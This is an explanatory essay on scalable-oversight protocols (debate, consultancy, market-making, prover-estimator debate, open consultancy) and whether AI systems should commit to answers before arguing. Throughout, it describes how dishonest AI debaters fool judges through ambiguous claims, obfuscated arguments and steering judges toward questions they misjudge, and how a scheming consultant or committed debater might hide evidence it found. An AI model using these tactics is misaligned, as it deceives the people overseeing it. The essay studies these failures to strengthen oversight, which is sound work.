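# Should AI systems commit to an answer before arguing for it?

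## What it means to commit to an answer before arguing

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system on work that its supervisor cannot check alone. In one family of proposals, AI systems argue in front of a judge (a person or a weaker model), who decides at the end which answer is right. In most of these proposals, the AI commits to an answer by fixing it on the record before giving any arguments for it. Commitment might make false answers easier to catch, but it might also lock an AI into a mistake that it then defends as skillfully as it can.

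Suppose an engineer asks a model whether a large program contains a flaw that would let an outsider read customers' records. The model has read all of the code, but the engineer has time to read perhaps a hundredth of it. If the model says no, the engineer can ask for reasons and check the functions it cites, but the flaw could still be somewhere else. The model may have missed it, or training may have taught the model that people like to hear "no". In both cases, the engineer sees a confident answer with plausible reasons.

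### Debate, consultancy and market-making

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems on a zero-sum game between two of them. Both see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the winner. If one debater says that a piece of code is safe, the other only has to point to the line that isn't. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and his co-authors treat as an empirical matter. After training, users can skip the debate and rely on the answer the system commits to at the start.

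In consultancy, one AI argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge may question it before deciding. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* as a baseline for debate and as a worst-case version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common method of training a model on people's ratings of its outputs. In that worst case, raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, so they reward whatever sounds true.

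In market-making, which Hubinger (2020) proposed in *AI safety via market making*, one model predicts what the judge will believe at the end of the process, and another looks for the argument that would move the judge furthest from that prediction, so neither has a fixed side. For example, the predictor might estimate that the engineer will end up 20% confident that there is a flaw. If the arguing model then points to a suspicious function and the engineer's confidence jumps, the predictor has to revise its prediction. This repeats until the predictions stop changing, and developers deploy only the predictor. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) takes up the idea as an alternative to debate for systems of several language models.

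In debate and consultancy, the judge's verdict determines the AI's reward, a number that training uses to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker judge model votes eight times on each solution. If six votes favour the solver, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Michael and colleagues scored their debaters, who were mostly people, by the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for their answer, so moving the judge from 50% to 80% raised a debater's score from −1 to about −0.32. In market-making, training rewards the predictor for accurately predicting the judge's beliefs and the arguer for shifting them.

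The truth affects these numbers only through the judge, so the judge's mistakes directly affect training. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out that a judge who accepts a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a judge who rejects a right one only withholds a reward.

### Four design choices inside "commitment"

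Two protocols can both require commitment and still have little in common, because the word covers at least four separate decisions.

Debate setups differ in who picks the answer. In most experiments, the researchers assign each AI a side, which it must defend whatever it believes. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did this for both debaters and consultants. In the original proposal, Irving and colleagues let debaters choose what to argue, and even let both choose the same answer, partly to avoid training agents to deceive. In their own experiment, however, they assigned one player to be honest and the other to lie.

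Later work returned to letting the AI choose its side. *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) proposed letting the consultant pick its answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added open debate, where one debater picks an answer and the other gets the opposite one. Elasky and colleagues go further by having a proposer write its own solution and a critic decide whether to agree with it.

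A model may commit to an answer it doesn't believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, described the judge's leanings to models before letting them pick a side, and the models tended to side with the judge over their own earlier views. Committing first can also settle the question before anyone argues. In the formal model in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026), agents announce answers one after another, and the judge may choose only among those answers. If all the agents announce the same answer, true or false, no debate takes place.

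A model can think before it commits to an answer and still commit before arguing. Many current models write out a chain of thought before their final answer, and in most of these protocols the judge never sees it. A debater with an assigned side has its answer before this private reasoning starts, so it can use the reasoning only to build a case. The solver that Kenton and colleagues trained in 2026 reasons in private first, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer, and only then faces the critic. Roger describes a variant in which the consultant thinks out loud and commits at the end. In the engineer's case, one model searches the code and then says "no", while another says "no" and then searches the code for support. Both commit before arguing, but there is much less reason to trust the second model's answer.

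Commitments also differ in whether the answer can be withdrawn. In the debate game, a debater who switches loses. Irving and colleagues give the example of a debater who recommends Alaska for a holiday, hears the case for Bali, and says "Wait, no...Hawaii!" They concede that this rule is unnatural in a human discussion, where both sides learn as they go, but they are interested in fully trained agents that already open with their best answer. Elasky and colleagues also forbid switching, whereas market-making depends on revision.

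Ambiguity can weaken a ban on withdrawing an answer. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, had people debate tricky physics questions and found that dishonest debaters exploited ambiguity by claiming to have meant whatever suited them at that point. Their remedy was to cross-examine several copies of a debater that cannot confer, so that a dishonest debater must settle the details of its story in advance or risk contradicting itself. A bare "no" to the engineer commits the model to very little if nobody has said what counts as a flaw.

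The judge may also commit early. Michael and colleagues had judges state a probability for each answer before reading any argument, then update the probabilities every round where the debaters could see them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), judges picked a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 both before and after reading the debate. The first answer helps researchers distinguish what judges already knew from what they learned in the debate. But it also gives judges a position to defend. Khan and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their baseline from judges who saw only the question and the possible answers.

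| Protocol | Who picks the answer | When it becomes fixed | Can the AI withdraw it? | Does the judge commit early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate as first proposed | Each debater | Before the first statement; private reasoning may come earlier | No, switching loses | No |
| Debate with assigned sides | The experimenter | Before private reasoning | No | In some studies |
| Consultancy | The experimenter, half the time wrongly | Before private reasoning | No | In some studies |
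| Open debate | One debater; the opponent gets the other answer | Before the debaters prepare their arguments | No | No |
| Open consultancy | The consultant | Before the justification, or after thinking aloud | No | No |
| Proposer–critic debate | The proposer; the critic agrees or disagrees | Before the speeches | No | No |
| Market-making | Nobody; a model predicts the judge's final belief | When the predictions settle | Yes, every round | No |

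### Why experiments assign sides 50/50

Although nobody would build a product that argues for a random answer, researchers have models do this to find out how much a judge learns from the arguments, which is very hard to see when a model is usually right.

If a model is right nine times in ten, an engineer who accepts every answer unread scores 90%. An engineer who checks carefully, catching half of the false answers and wrongly rejecting one true answer in twenty, scores 90.5%, so accuracy alone barely distinguishes careful supervision from none. If a coin flip decides which side the model defends, the first engineer scores 50% and the second 72.5%. A researcher who had worked on the consultancy experiments made this point in a reply to Roger's post, and added that the team never meant a 50/50 consultant as a way to answer questions in practice.

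Random assignment also isolates the advantage of arguing for the right side, which is supposed to make debate work. Heckett and Conitzer (2025) note in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* that people often set up adversarial debates between parties with no stake in the question, on the idea that whoever has the right side will generally find more and better arguments. Giving the same AI each side in turn shows how large that advantage is.

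A deployed system would choose its own answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the usual situation as a person deciding whether to accept what one model has said. This is consultancy without the coin flip that assigns the model an answer. A model trained by debate would also choose its own answer. The researcher who replied to Roger expects such a model to pick the answer it predicts will convince the judge, then defend it against the answer next most likely to win.

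This limits what we can infer about deployment from assigned-side results, which could mislead in either direction. Elasky and colleagues object that the consultant has to defend answers it would never have given, which may make consultancy look worse than it should. But random assignment also spreads false answers evenly across easy and hard questions, whereas a model's own false answers probably cluster on the hard ones, as Kenton and colleagues suggested in 2024. Assigned-side results therefore under-represent the cases where a judge most needs help. The 2024 "open" results only partly fix this. Kenton and colleagues took existing assigned-side transcripts and kept those where the assignment happened to match the model's own direct answer, so no model in them was defending a side because it had picked it.

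### Exposure or entrenchment

The argument for commitment is that it helps expose dishonest answers. Suppose a model tells an engineer that some code has no flaw, and an opponent points to an unchecked input on the login page. Without commitment, the model could retreat to "no serious flaw", and then to "no flaw that an outsider would find", instead of having to defend its original claim or lose. Irving and colleagues argue that declaring a claim in advance reduces the range of arguments the honest side must answer. For commitment to work, the claim must be precise enough to hold the model to, and someone must be able to challenge it.

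The case against committing first starts with an honest mistake. The model glances at the code, answers "no", and then finds the unchecked input while preparing its defence. Its reward now depends on persuading the engineer of "no", and it loses if it withdraws, so it has a reason to hide the most useful thing it has found. From then on it writes post-hoc reasoning, produced to support an answer it has already settled on. It may also suffer from entrenchment, giving the new evidence too little weight because it has taken a position. Roger adds that when sides are assigned and only a long calculation can settle the question, an advocate has little reason to start one in front of the judge, since half the time the result will favour the other side.

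Both accounts could be true, since one is mainly about what a judge can catch and the other about what commitment does to the advocate, but their predictions differ. If the exposure account is right, forcing a dishonest debater to keep its answer, with everything else unchanged, should make judges reject more false answers without rejecting many more true ones. The gain should be large when an opponent can use the fixed claim and small in consultancy, which has no opponent.

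If the entrenchment view is right, models that answer first and reason afterwards should be wrong more often than models that reason first. They should also keep wrong answers despite evidence that would have led them to a different answer had they not yet committed. Judges who hear only the model's own defence should accept the false answers it chose about as readily as the true ones. If judges also become entrenched, those who record an opinion before hearing the arguments should change their views less than those who don't.

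Researchers most often compare assigned-side debate with assigned-side consultancy. Both setups fix the answer in advance, so the comparison tests the effect of an opponent rather than the effect of commitment, and it cannot decide between the two accounts.

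## Theory: why a fixed answer makes lying harder in debate

The argument that commitment exposes false answers is mostly theoretical and starts from the rules of the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed.

### The debate game

The two agents, Alice and Bob, both answer the question before they start debating. Their statements are each about a sentence long, and the debate has a fixed limit on how many they can make in total. The human judge follows a plain instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

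Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one resigns, doubting that another statement would change the judge's mind. The judge's feeling of certainty is a poor reason to stop earlier. A judge who forgot about passports would have felt certain of Bali after the second statement, and one who had never heard of expedited passports would have felt certain of Alaska after the third.

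Under the rule against switching, Alice loses if she drops Alaska for Hawaii instead of raising the passport, even if Hawaii is the best of the three, because Bali was a good enough objection to Alaska. The rule keeps the debate short. If the judge can compare any two destinations, two statements are enough to find the best one, since Alice names a place and Bob names a better one if there is one. Against a strong opponent, Alice can therefore win only by opening with the best. If Alice may switch, she can answer Bob's better suggestion with a still better one. Bob then has to look for a flaw in that, and the judge ends up hearing about Bali's beaches, Alaska's summers and everything else relevant to the choice.

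Irving and colleagues picture those points and counterpoints as a tree. A debate between committed agents follows a single path through it. If both agents are strong, each takes the best branch at its turn, so the end of the path is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game between two Go professionals is evidence about which plays better.

The formal model replaces the human judge with H, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. In a debate of two statements about a question q, Alice wins if she can make a statement x that H accepts whatever reply y Bob gives. In symbols, this is ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further statement adds another ∃ ("there is") for Alice or ∀ ("for every") for Bob. With polynomially many statements, perfect play gives the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of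 problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

The order of the symbols means that Alice must settle on x before Bob chooses y. If Alice could revise x after hearing y, the condition would become ∀y ∃x H(q, x, y). This is easier to meet, because Alice could answer each objection with a different x.

### What a liar loses by committing

A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose customer records have leaked through one of three services: login, search or billing. The leak was in login. An honest debater and a liar argue in front of an engineer who has time for one piece of evidence from each. The honest debater goes first and can show a log proving that billing was idle or one proving that search was idle. The liar can reply with an old bug report about search or one about billing. The engineer will blame the service in the bug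 report unless a log has already cleared it.

| Honest debater shows | Liar replies with | Engineer's suspects, most likely first |
|---|---|---|
| Billing was idle | Search bug report | Search, login, billing |
| Billing was idle | Billing bug report | Login, search, billing |
| Search was idle | Search bug report | Login, billing, search |
| Search was idle | Billing bug report | Billing, login, search |

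If the liar doesn't have to name a culprit, it wins every time, because it can wait to see which service the honest debater clears and then accuse the other one.

A liar that has to name a culprit first always loses. If it names search, the honest debater shows that search was idle, and the engineer then ranks login above search whichever bug report the liar produces. The billing report leaves the engineer suspecting billing most, but that doesn't help the liar, because the engineer chooses only between the debaters' two answers, login and search. The liar loses in the same way if it names billing.

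More generally, let t be the true answer, h the honest debater's move and l the liar's reply. To win, the liar needs the judge to prefer some wrong answer w to t. Without commitment, the liar wins if ∀h ∃l ∃w, meaning that for every honest move, some reply makes some wrong answer look better than the truth. With commitment, the liar wins only if ∃w ∀h ∃l, meaning that the same wrong answer can be made to look better than the truth whatever the honest debater does. A liar who can win with commitment can always win without it, but the example shows that the reverse doesn't hold. Longer debates add more moves, but a committed liar still has to choose w before any of them. Irving and colleagues included both versions in a digit-recognition experiment, calling them "precommit" and "no precommit", and still let the committed liar pick whichever lie worked best.

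The honest debater gains most from hearing the lie before choosing its evidence. If it had to choose a log before hearing the lie, half the time it would clear a service the liar hadn't blamed, and a liar who had committed to an answer would win those debates.

The gain also depends on the number of wrong answers. With twenty services, an honest debater facing an uncommitted liar might have to clear nineteen of them, but needs only one log to clear the service that a committed liar has named. With only two possible answers, commitment gains nothing by this argument, because the liar has to defend the single wrong answer anyway. This applies to the yes-or-no question of whether a program has a flaw, and to any experiment in which the judge picks between two given answers. In these cases, commitment can help only by holding the liar to its supporting claims.

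### Commitment to intermediate claims

Counting primes is the standard example. A computer can quickly check whether one number is prime, but every known way of counting all the primes up to 2ⁿ takes time that grows exponentially with n. In a debate, Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong, and Bob picks a half with a wrong count. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they repeat this until one number remains and the judge tests it. A range of about a billion numbers takes thirty splits.

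Barnes and colleagues use a small range as an example. A liar claims that there are 9 primes up to 20, when there are 8. The liar says that 5 of them are no bigger than 10, although there are only 4 (2, 3, 5 and 7). When challenged, the liar says that 2 of those 5 are from 6 to 10, where the only prime is 7. After splitting the range once or twice more, the liar has to claim that a number such as 9 is prime, and the judge can see that 9 is 3 × 3.

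At every split, the liar has to include the extra prime in the count for one of the halves, and it can't change that count afterwards. If it could revise its counts after the honest debater picked a half, it would move the extra prime to the other half each time. When the debate got down to a single number, the liar's claim about that number would be true.

The critic's commitments matter as well. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. Alice can't respond by finding fault with one line after another, because she said this was the first mistake. The judge only has to check one inference, perhaps without understanding most of the words in it. For arguments that add up many weak pieces of evidence, Irving and colleagues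 suggest that debaters state their confidence in each piece. An opponent could then attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated their confidence in it.

Kovařík and Carey (2019) give a more general account in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, which models debate as a game in which both sides pick answers simultaneously before any argument. In their example, two debaters argue over whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, and the judge may inspect one pixel. One debater says that a brown patch in the middle is the dog's ear. The other says that it is a collar on a white cat, and must then keep everything else it says consistent with a white cat with a brown collar. A debater loses by contradicting its answer, contradicting an earlier commitment, or making a claim that the judge can check and find false. Kovařík and Carey expect this to favour whoever is describing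 the real picture, and they think such commitments are critical to whether debate works.

Their theorems don't cover commitments of this kind, though. In the simplified game they analyse, debaters can only reveal individual features of the world. Suppose the right answer is "yes" only if a hundred features all equal 1, and they all do. The honest debater has to reveal all hundred, while the liar says "no" and reveals nothing relevant. If a question depends on even one more feature than each debater has turns to reveal, the outcome can be as wrong as possible. Making debaters commit to intermediate claims would fix this case, because the honest debater could ask which feature is 0, the liar would have to name one, and the judge would check it. Kovařík and Carey leave to future work whether consistency gives the honest debater the same advantage in ordinary language.

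### Cross-examination

In Barnes and colleagues' physics debates, dishonest debaters also dodged questions and steered attention away from the weak parts of their case. The researchers tried making debaters commit to claims in advance and using formats that focus on one claim at a time. The ambiguity described in the previous section was a problem for both approaches.

A liar who wants to prove Y can use an ambiguous claim X, arguing that X is true and that X implies Y. One reading of X is true but doesn't imply Y, and another implies Y but is false. The liar gives the first reading when challenged on whether X is true, and the second when challenged on whether X implies Y. In one debate, a liar argued that when air escapes from a bubble inside a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and water spills over the side of the tub. The displacement does increase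 if "the iceberg" means only the remaining ice, but whether water spills depends on the displacement of the ice and air together, which stays the same. Explaining this to a judge is hard when a debater's whole argument has to fit into 250 characters.

Cross-examination works by saving a copy of the debater each time it makes a claim. The opponent can question that copy later, and the copy has no information about which part of the argument the opponent has since attacked. The opponent may ask a question around ten times and show the judge whichever answer is most useful.

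In the prime-counting debate, the honest debater asks the copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy says no, the claim of 2 primes is false. If it says yes, the claim is true, but the liar has counted 5 in both parts of the range, so the parts no longer support the total. If the copies disagree, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. The liar has to choose a reading before it knows which one it will need, just as the committed liar had to name a service before seeing the log.

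In the idealised setting, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. Ordinary debate fails when a single step of a computation is too large to write into the transcript, because a liar can describe the step vaguely and keep changing the details. With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask copies of the liar about one digit of the step at a time.

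Since nobody can copy a person, Barnes and colleagues suggest two substitutes. If a debater's answer surprises the opponent, the debate can go back to the original claim and restart with that answer fixed. Or a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate can answer the question. They also see two possible weaknesses. A liar might stay vague throughout, although a debater who won't say whether a claim is true shouldn't then be able to rely on it. The game may also have no stable solution, because each debater has to coordinate with some copies of itself while staying unpredictable to others. This could make training erratic.

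### Lies that nobody can locate

Holding a dishonest debater to its claims works only if someone can find the false claim. Later in 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. In what they call an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but only a few of the many steps are wrong and neither debater knows which.

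One example uses RSA-2048, a very large number from cryptography. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but the debaters can't factor it. A liar who claims that it is prime picks some number X and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it, choosing X so that both claims look equally plausible. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but can't reliably tell which without factoring the number. The liar still hasn't lost, even though it has stuck to its answer and committed to both claims in unambiguous words.

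A liar can construct such arguments by a general method. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks another claim A that has about a 50% chance of being true, then argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these two claims is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. The liar then splits each claim in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 small claims and only one is false, so a judge who checks one at random will almost certainly find that it is true.

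Even the prime-counting debate fails if the debaters can only estimate the counts. Suppose the liar's total is 8 too high. Barnes and colleagues explain that the liar can spread the excess evenly over the two halves, and an honest debater who can't tell them apart has to challenge one at random. The disputed count is then about 4 too high, and with each further split it falls to 2, then 1, after which the liar is probably telling the truth about whatever is left.

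Judges can't simply reject long arguments with no visible flaw, because honest arguments often look the same. A liar can say that a sound argument must have a mistake somewhere, just as an honest debater would say about an obfuscated one. In one honest argument that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a small claim to side with the honest debater. They conclude that debate is trustworthy only when a random search would turn up a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it would take many errors to overturn it.

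Irving and colleagues had already proposed letting agents admit ignorance when a question is too hard to debate. The judge rewards an agent who successfully argues that the question can't be settled. Alice might say that Alaska and Bali are too different to rank, and Bob would then have to find an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets.

Some cases allow a cleaner test. Suppose the question is who wins a certain board game, and the debate has room for a hundred moves. Alice says the game will take longer than that. They play, with Alice stalling and Bob trying to finish. If Bob wins within a hundred moves, the question was answerable.

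If an agent could always plead ignorance successfully, debate would be useless, but the developers would at least notice. They might not notice an agent that failed to admit ignorance when it should have. Obfuscated arguments are a problem for this proposal because nobody has an equivalent of the hundred-move test for them. Both sides can plead that the matter is beyond them, and the judge can't tell whose plea is justified. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes obfuscated arguments as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw.

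### Prover-estimator debate

A newer protocol lets the honest critic put a number on its ignorance. It comes from Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, whose July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem. The two AI systems have different jobs, and they speak in this order:

1. The prover answers the question yes or no.
2. The estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
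3. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into subclaims.
4. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 3 to 5 repeat for that subclaim.
6. At the last level, human judgement settles the remaining claim.

The prover earns a reward when it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's error, and the estimator loses the same amount. In the last round, the error is the gap between the estimator's probability and the human verdict. In earlier rounds, it is an inconsistency, such as giving a claim a 70% chance and then giving its subclaims probabilities that imply 40%. Later rounds carry more weight, so an estimator can't gain by lying early and telling the truth at the end.

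The prover has to commit to its answer, its subclaims and the direction of the estimator's error before it sees the next set of probabilities. The estimator has to commit to those probabilities before it knows which one the prover will attack, but it never has to defend a rival answer or say where the flaw in the prover's argument is.

Suppose the prover claims that a composite number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten intervals, and says that none of them contains a factor. Assume for simplicity that there is only one factor to find. The estimator has run the fast test, which shows that a factor exists, so it gives each interval a 90% chance of being empty and gives zero chance to all ten being empty. The prover picks an interval and says that 90% is too low. If the judge could check that interval directly, the prover would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the other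 time, for an average of zero. To gain on average, the prover would need better information than the estimator about where the factor is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy the prover uses in this game, there is an estimator, needing only moderately more computation, that keeps the prover's average reward close to or below a level set by how often its answers are right. They also prove that an honest prover can guarantee itself a positive average reward if it knows the answers to all its subclaims and its argument is stable.

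An argument is stable if small errors in its subclaims have limited effects on its conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a critic has to overturn a quarter of those positive studies to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. A hundred-step proof that fails if any step fails has a ρ of 100. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1) in a debate with d levels of subclaims, so it is close to zero for a fragile argument. The protocol therefore rejects some correct arguments because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones.

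The guarantees also hold only on average, so the verdict on any one question may be wrong. The proof constructs the estimator with a procedure that requires the true answers, so nobody could run it. Whether ordinary training would find such an estimator is an open question. The construction works only once the prover's strategy is fixed, so Brown-Cohen and his co-authors recommend training towards an outcome in which the prover settles on a strategy first and the estimator responds to it.

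### Judges with systematic errors

Commitment doesn't help against a lie that the judge will believe no matter what anyone says. If the engineer believes that search is always to blame and dismisses the log showing otherwise, the liar only has to say "search". In the notation above, the liar has found one w that works against every h. The honest debater does learn which belief to attack, but its argument may depend on premises that both debaters accept and the judge doesn't.

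Irving and colleagues worry about this problem, which they call belief bias. It is the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. They suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, finding and training better judges, changing the instructions, and learning which questions people can't judge so as not to use debate for those. A majority vote can correct mistakes that differ from judge to judge, but not a mistake they all share.

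The theorems assume that the judge answers the final small questions correctly, so they don't cover this problem. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety argument lists "good human input" as a key assumption. The sketch covers only questions about AI research that involve no value judgements, where they expect people to have less systematic bias. But the assumption has to hold for the questions that reach the judge, and the debaters have a large influence on which questions those are. Even a judge who is rarely wrong overall could often be wrong in debates if a liar learns to steer them towards questions the judge tends to get wrong.

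### Debaters who find out they were wrong

The ban on withdrawing also gives an honest debater a reason to keep defending an answer it has found to be false, and perhaps to defend it badly. Irving and colleagues point out that a player who is behind in a win-or-lose game gains from making the result more random, which misleading the judge may do. They suggest that the judge could give a score between −1 and 1 instead of declaring a winner, so that a desperate move that makes things worse on average would lower the debater's expected score.

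They also consider using a separate agent for each statement and scoring each statement on its own. The agent that speaks seventh would then have no reason to defend a mistake made by the agent that spoke second. But the judge would have to rate individual statements in the middle of a debate, which may be much harder than picking an overall winner. Agents are also harder to train in games with many players.

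An agent may discover during a debate that the answer it committed to is wrong. Irving and colleagues' main response is that training should make this rare by teaching agents to open with their best answer. An agent can also simulate a debate with itself before answering, so that it finds the mistake while it can still change its answer. But how well this works depends on how close training gets to perfect play, which they say no practical system will reach. An agent that is still learning, or that meets an unfamiliar kind of question, can still commit to a wrong answer and then have a strong incentive to defend it.

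Letting debaters pick the same answer removes part of the problem. If Bob also thinks that Alaska is best, Bob can say so and compete to give the more useful reasons. But under the scoring rule in Kovařík and Carey, each debater loses points for the distance between its answer and the judge's final belief, and gains points for its opponent's distance. Two identical answers therefore score zero whatever the judge believes, so neither debater gains by exposing an error they share.

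The best strategy in the simplified game is to pick an answer within the range of beliefs that the debate could lead the judge to hold. That range contains only the truth if each debater has enough turns to reveal all the relevant evidence, but with fewer turns it may not contain the truth at all. In one example, the true answer is 0 or 1 and depends on whether the number of features equal to 1 is even or odd. A judge who hasn't seen every feature still thinks each answer is 50% likely, so both debaters do best by answering 0.5, which is always wrong.

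## Theory: protocols that leave the answer open

A debater that discovers halfway through a debate that its answer is wrong still has to defend it. Open consultancy is meant to make this rare by letting the model choose its answer, after thinking first if that helps. In market-making, the arguing model has no answer to defend.

### Open consultancy

During training, the consultant picks a side and writes a justification for it. The judge reads the consultant's choice and justification, then estimates how likely that side is to be correct. The consultant's reward is this estimate. In *Open consultancy*, Roger suggests that after training, developers ask the model which side it would defend and take that as the answer, without a judge. This works only if training a model to be convincing also teaches it to choose the correct side.

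Let T be the convincingness of the true answer, which is the probability the judge gives it after hearing the consultant's best case for it. Let F be the same for the false answer. A consultant scores T by defending the truth and F by defending the falsehood, so one that knows both numbers picks the truth if and only if T > F, as Roger points out.

Suppose the engineer's program contains a flaw. The best case for "yes, there is a flaw" leaves the engineer 80% confident in "yes", and the best case for "no" leaves them 65% confident in "no". The consultant therefore receives a reward of 0.80 for the truth and 0.65 for the lie. Roger is concerned with models that may be scheming, or secretly working towards goals of their own. A scheming consultant might prefer the flaw to stay in the program, but it would receive 0.15 less reward each time it said "no", and training weakens behaviour that lowers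 reward.

With the same numbers, the engineer learns nothing from an assigned-side consultant. The engineer ends up 80% confident in the right answer if the coin flip assigns "yes" and 65% confident in the wrong one if it assigns "no", and accepts the consultant's answer either way. To do better than a coin flip, the engineer would have to know that arguments for a true answer to this sort of question usually produce about 80% confidence, and treat 65% as a warning sign. In open consultancy, the consultant makes that comparison itself when it picks a side.

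If T and F are equal, the reward doesn't favour either answer, and a scheming consultant can give the wrong one every time. With assigned sides, it would still give the right answer half the time. Roger replies that anyone who knew T and F were equal for a question should toss a coin instead of consulting an AI.

The judge also has to ignore the fact that the consultant chose its side. Otherwise, the judge would trust the consultant more as it became more reliable, until the consultant got the top score for anything it said and training could no longer change it. Roger therefore wants the judge to score each justification as if a coin flip had chosen the side. Developers could train such a judge on questions with known answers, by having it guess whether a consultant that was assigned its side is defending the truth.

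Ordinary RLHF is already close to open consultancy. The model chooses what to say, and it earns a reward when a reward model (a second model that stands in for human raters) scores the output highly. For questions that need a justification, scoring highly is close to being convincing. Roger notes two differences. Reward models usually score other things besides convincingness, and they may have memorised the true answers to training questions, which can't happen with questions nobody knows the answer to.

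### A noisy judge

Roger argues that open consultancy can even beat debate, because a debate's verdict depends on how the arguments turn out in that one debate, while a consultant chooses its side based on how they turn out on average.

In Roger's first toy case, convincingness is a score that varies randomly. The true answer's score averages ε and the false answer's averages −ε, and both have spread σ, which is much larger than ε. With ε = 0.1 and σ = 1, the true answer gets the higher score, and debate is therefore right, only about 56% of the time. A consultant that can't predict the random part does best by always choosing the answer with the higher average, which is the true one. The case assumes that hearing the two arguments side by side doesn't change how convincing either one is, which Roger admits is somewhat unrealistic.

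In another toy case, the judge reads only Spanish, but the AI doesn't know this. The AI supports its answers with quotations from a long collection of texts. When a Spanish quotation supports the right answer, the judge becomes certain of that answer. Otherwise, the judge gives it a 50% chance of being right. If 2% of the questions have a relevant passage in Spanish, debate gives the right answer 51% of the time. A consultant that always defends the truth scores 0.51 on average, and lying never scores more than 0.50, so the consultant does best by always telling the truth, in case the judge can read the evidence.

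The second case works only because the consultant doesn't know the judge's weakness. If it found out which passages were in Spanish, it could lie about all the others without being penalized. Training might also take a long time to pick up a margin as small as 0.01. Still, a judge who is right only slightly more often than chance can, over many questions, teach a model to be right almost always.

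### Reasoning before choosing

Letting the consultant choose which side to argue also changes whether honest work is rewarded. Suppose the question is whether a mathematical statement is true. Only a long calculation can settle it, and nobody can guess the result beforehand. If the consultant writes out the calculation for the judge and it supports the consultant's side, the judge becomes 95% confident in that side. If it supports the other side, the judge is only 5% confident in the consultant's side. A vague but plausible essay leaves the judge 60% confident in whichever side it argues for.

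A model with an assigned side earns 0.95 from the calculation half the time and 0.05 the other half, an average of 0.50, so it writes the essay. A model that may calculate before choosing a side earns 0.95 every time, so it does the calculation. Roger adds that the judge could encourage this, because starting a calculation that might go either way can be a sign of good faith.

A consultant that thinks aloud first still fixes an answer before defending it, but most of the persuasive work has happened by then.

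The researcher from the consultancy experiments who replied to Roger thought that debate could get the same benefit. A model could sample many chains of thought and use the answers they reach to decide what to defend. Roger agreed that this often works for the correct side but thought it might be a terrible way to argue for the incorrect one. An honest calculation seldom ends at the wrong answer, so the debater on the wrong side has to work backwards from its conclusion.

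Roger would instead give the judge both the consultant's reasoning and the speeches of two ordinary debaters, who may argue about that reasoning. The judge still makes the final decision, so people can follow how the answer was reached. But Roger expects the debaters to be less truth-seeking when they argue about the consultant's reasoning than they usually are. On some tasks, the consultant's reasoning may be much better evidence than anything the debaters say, in which case Roger finds it odd to call the result a debate.

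### Objections to open consultancy

The same researcher objected that nothing in the proposal is specific to consultancy, since a model trained by debate would also choose its answer. The fair comparison would be between open consultancy and open debate. Roger conceded the point and said the post hadn't really considered debate as a source of reward.

Roger suggests combining the two methods through distilled debate, in which a model predicts who would win a debate and the prediction is used as the answer. This keeps the benefit of an opponent who points out mistakes, and it averages out the judge's noise. But people no longer get a verdict they can follow, and the model is no longer rewarded for calculating before it picks a side.

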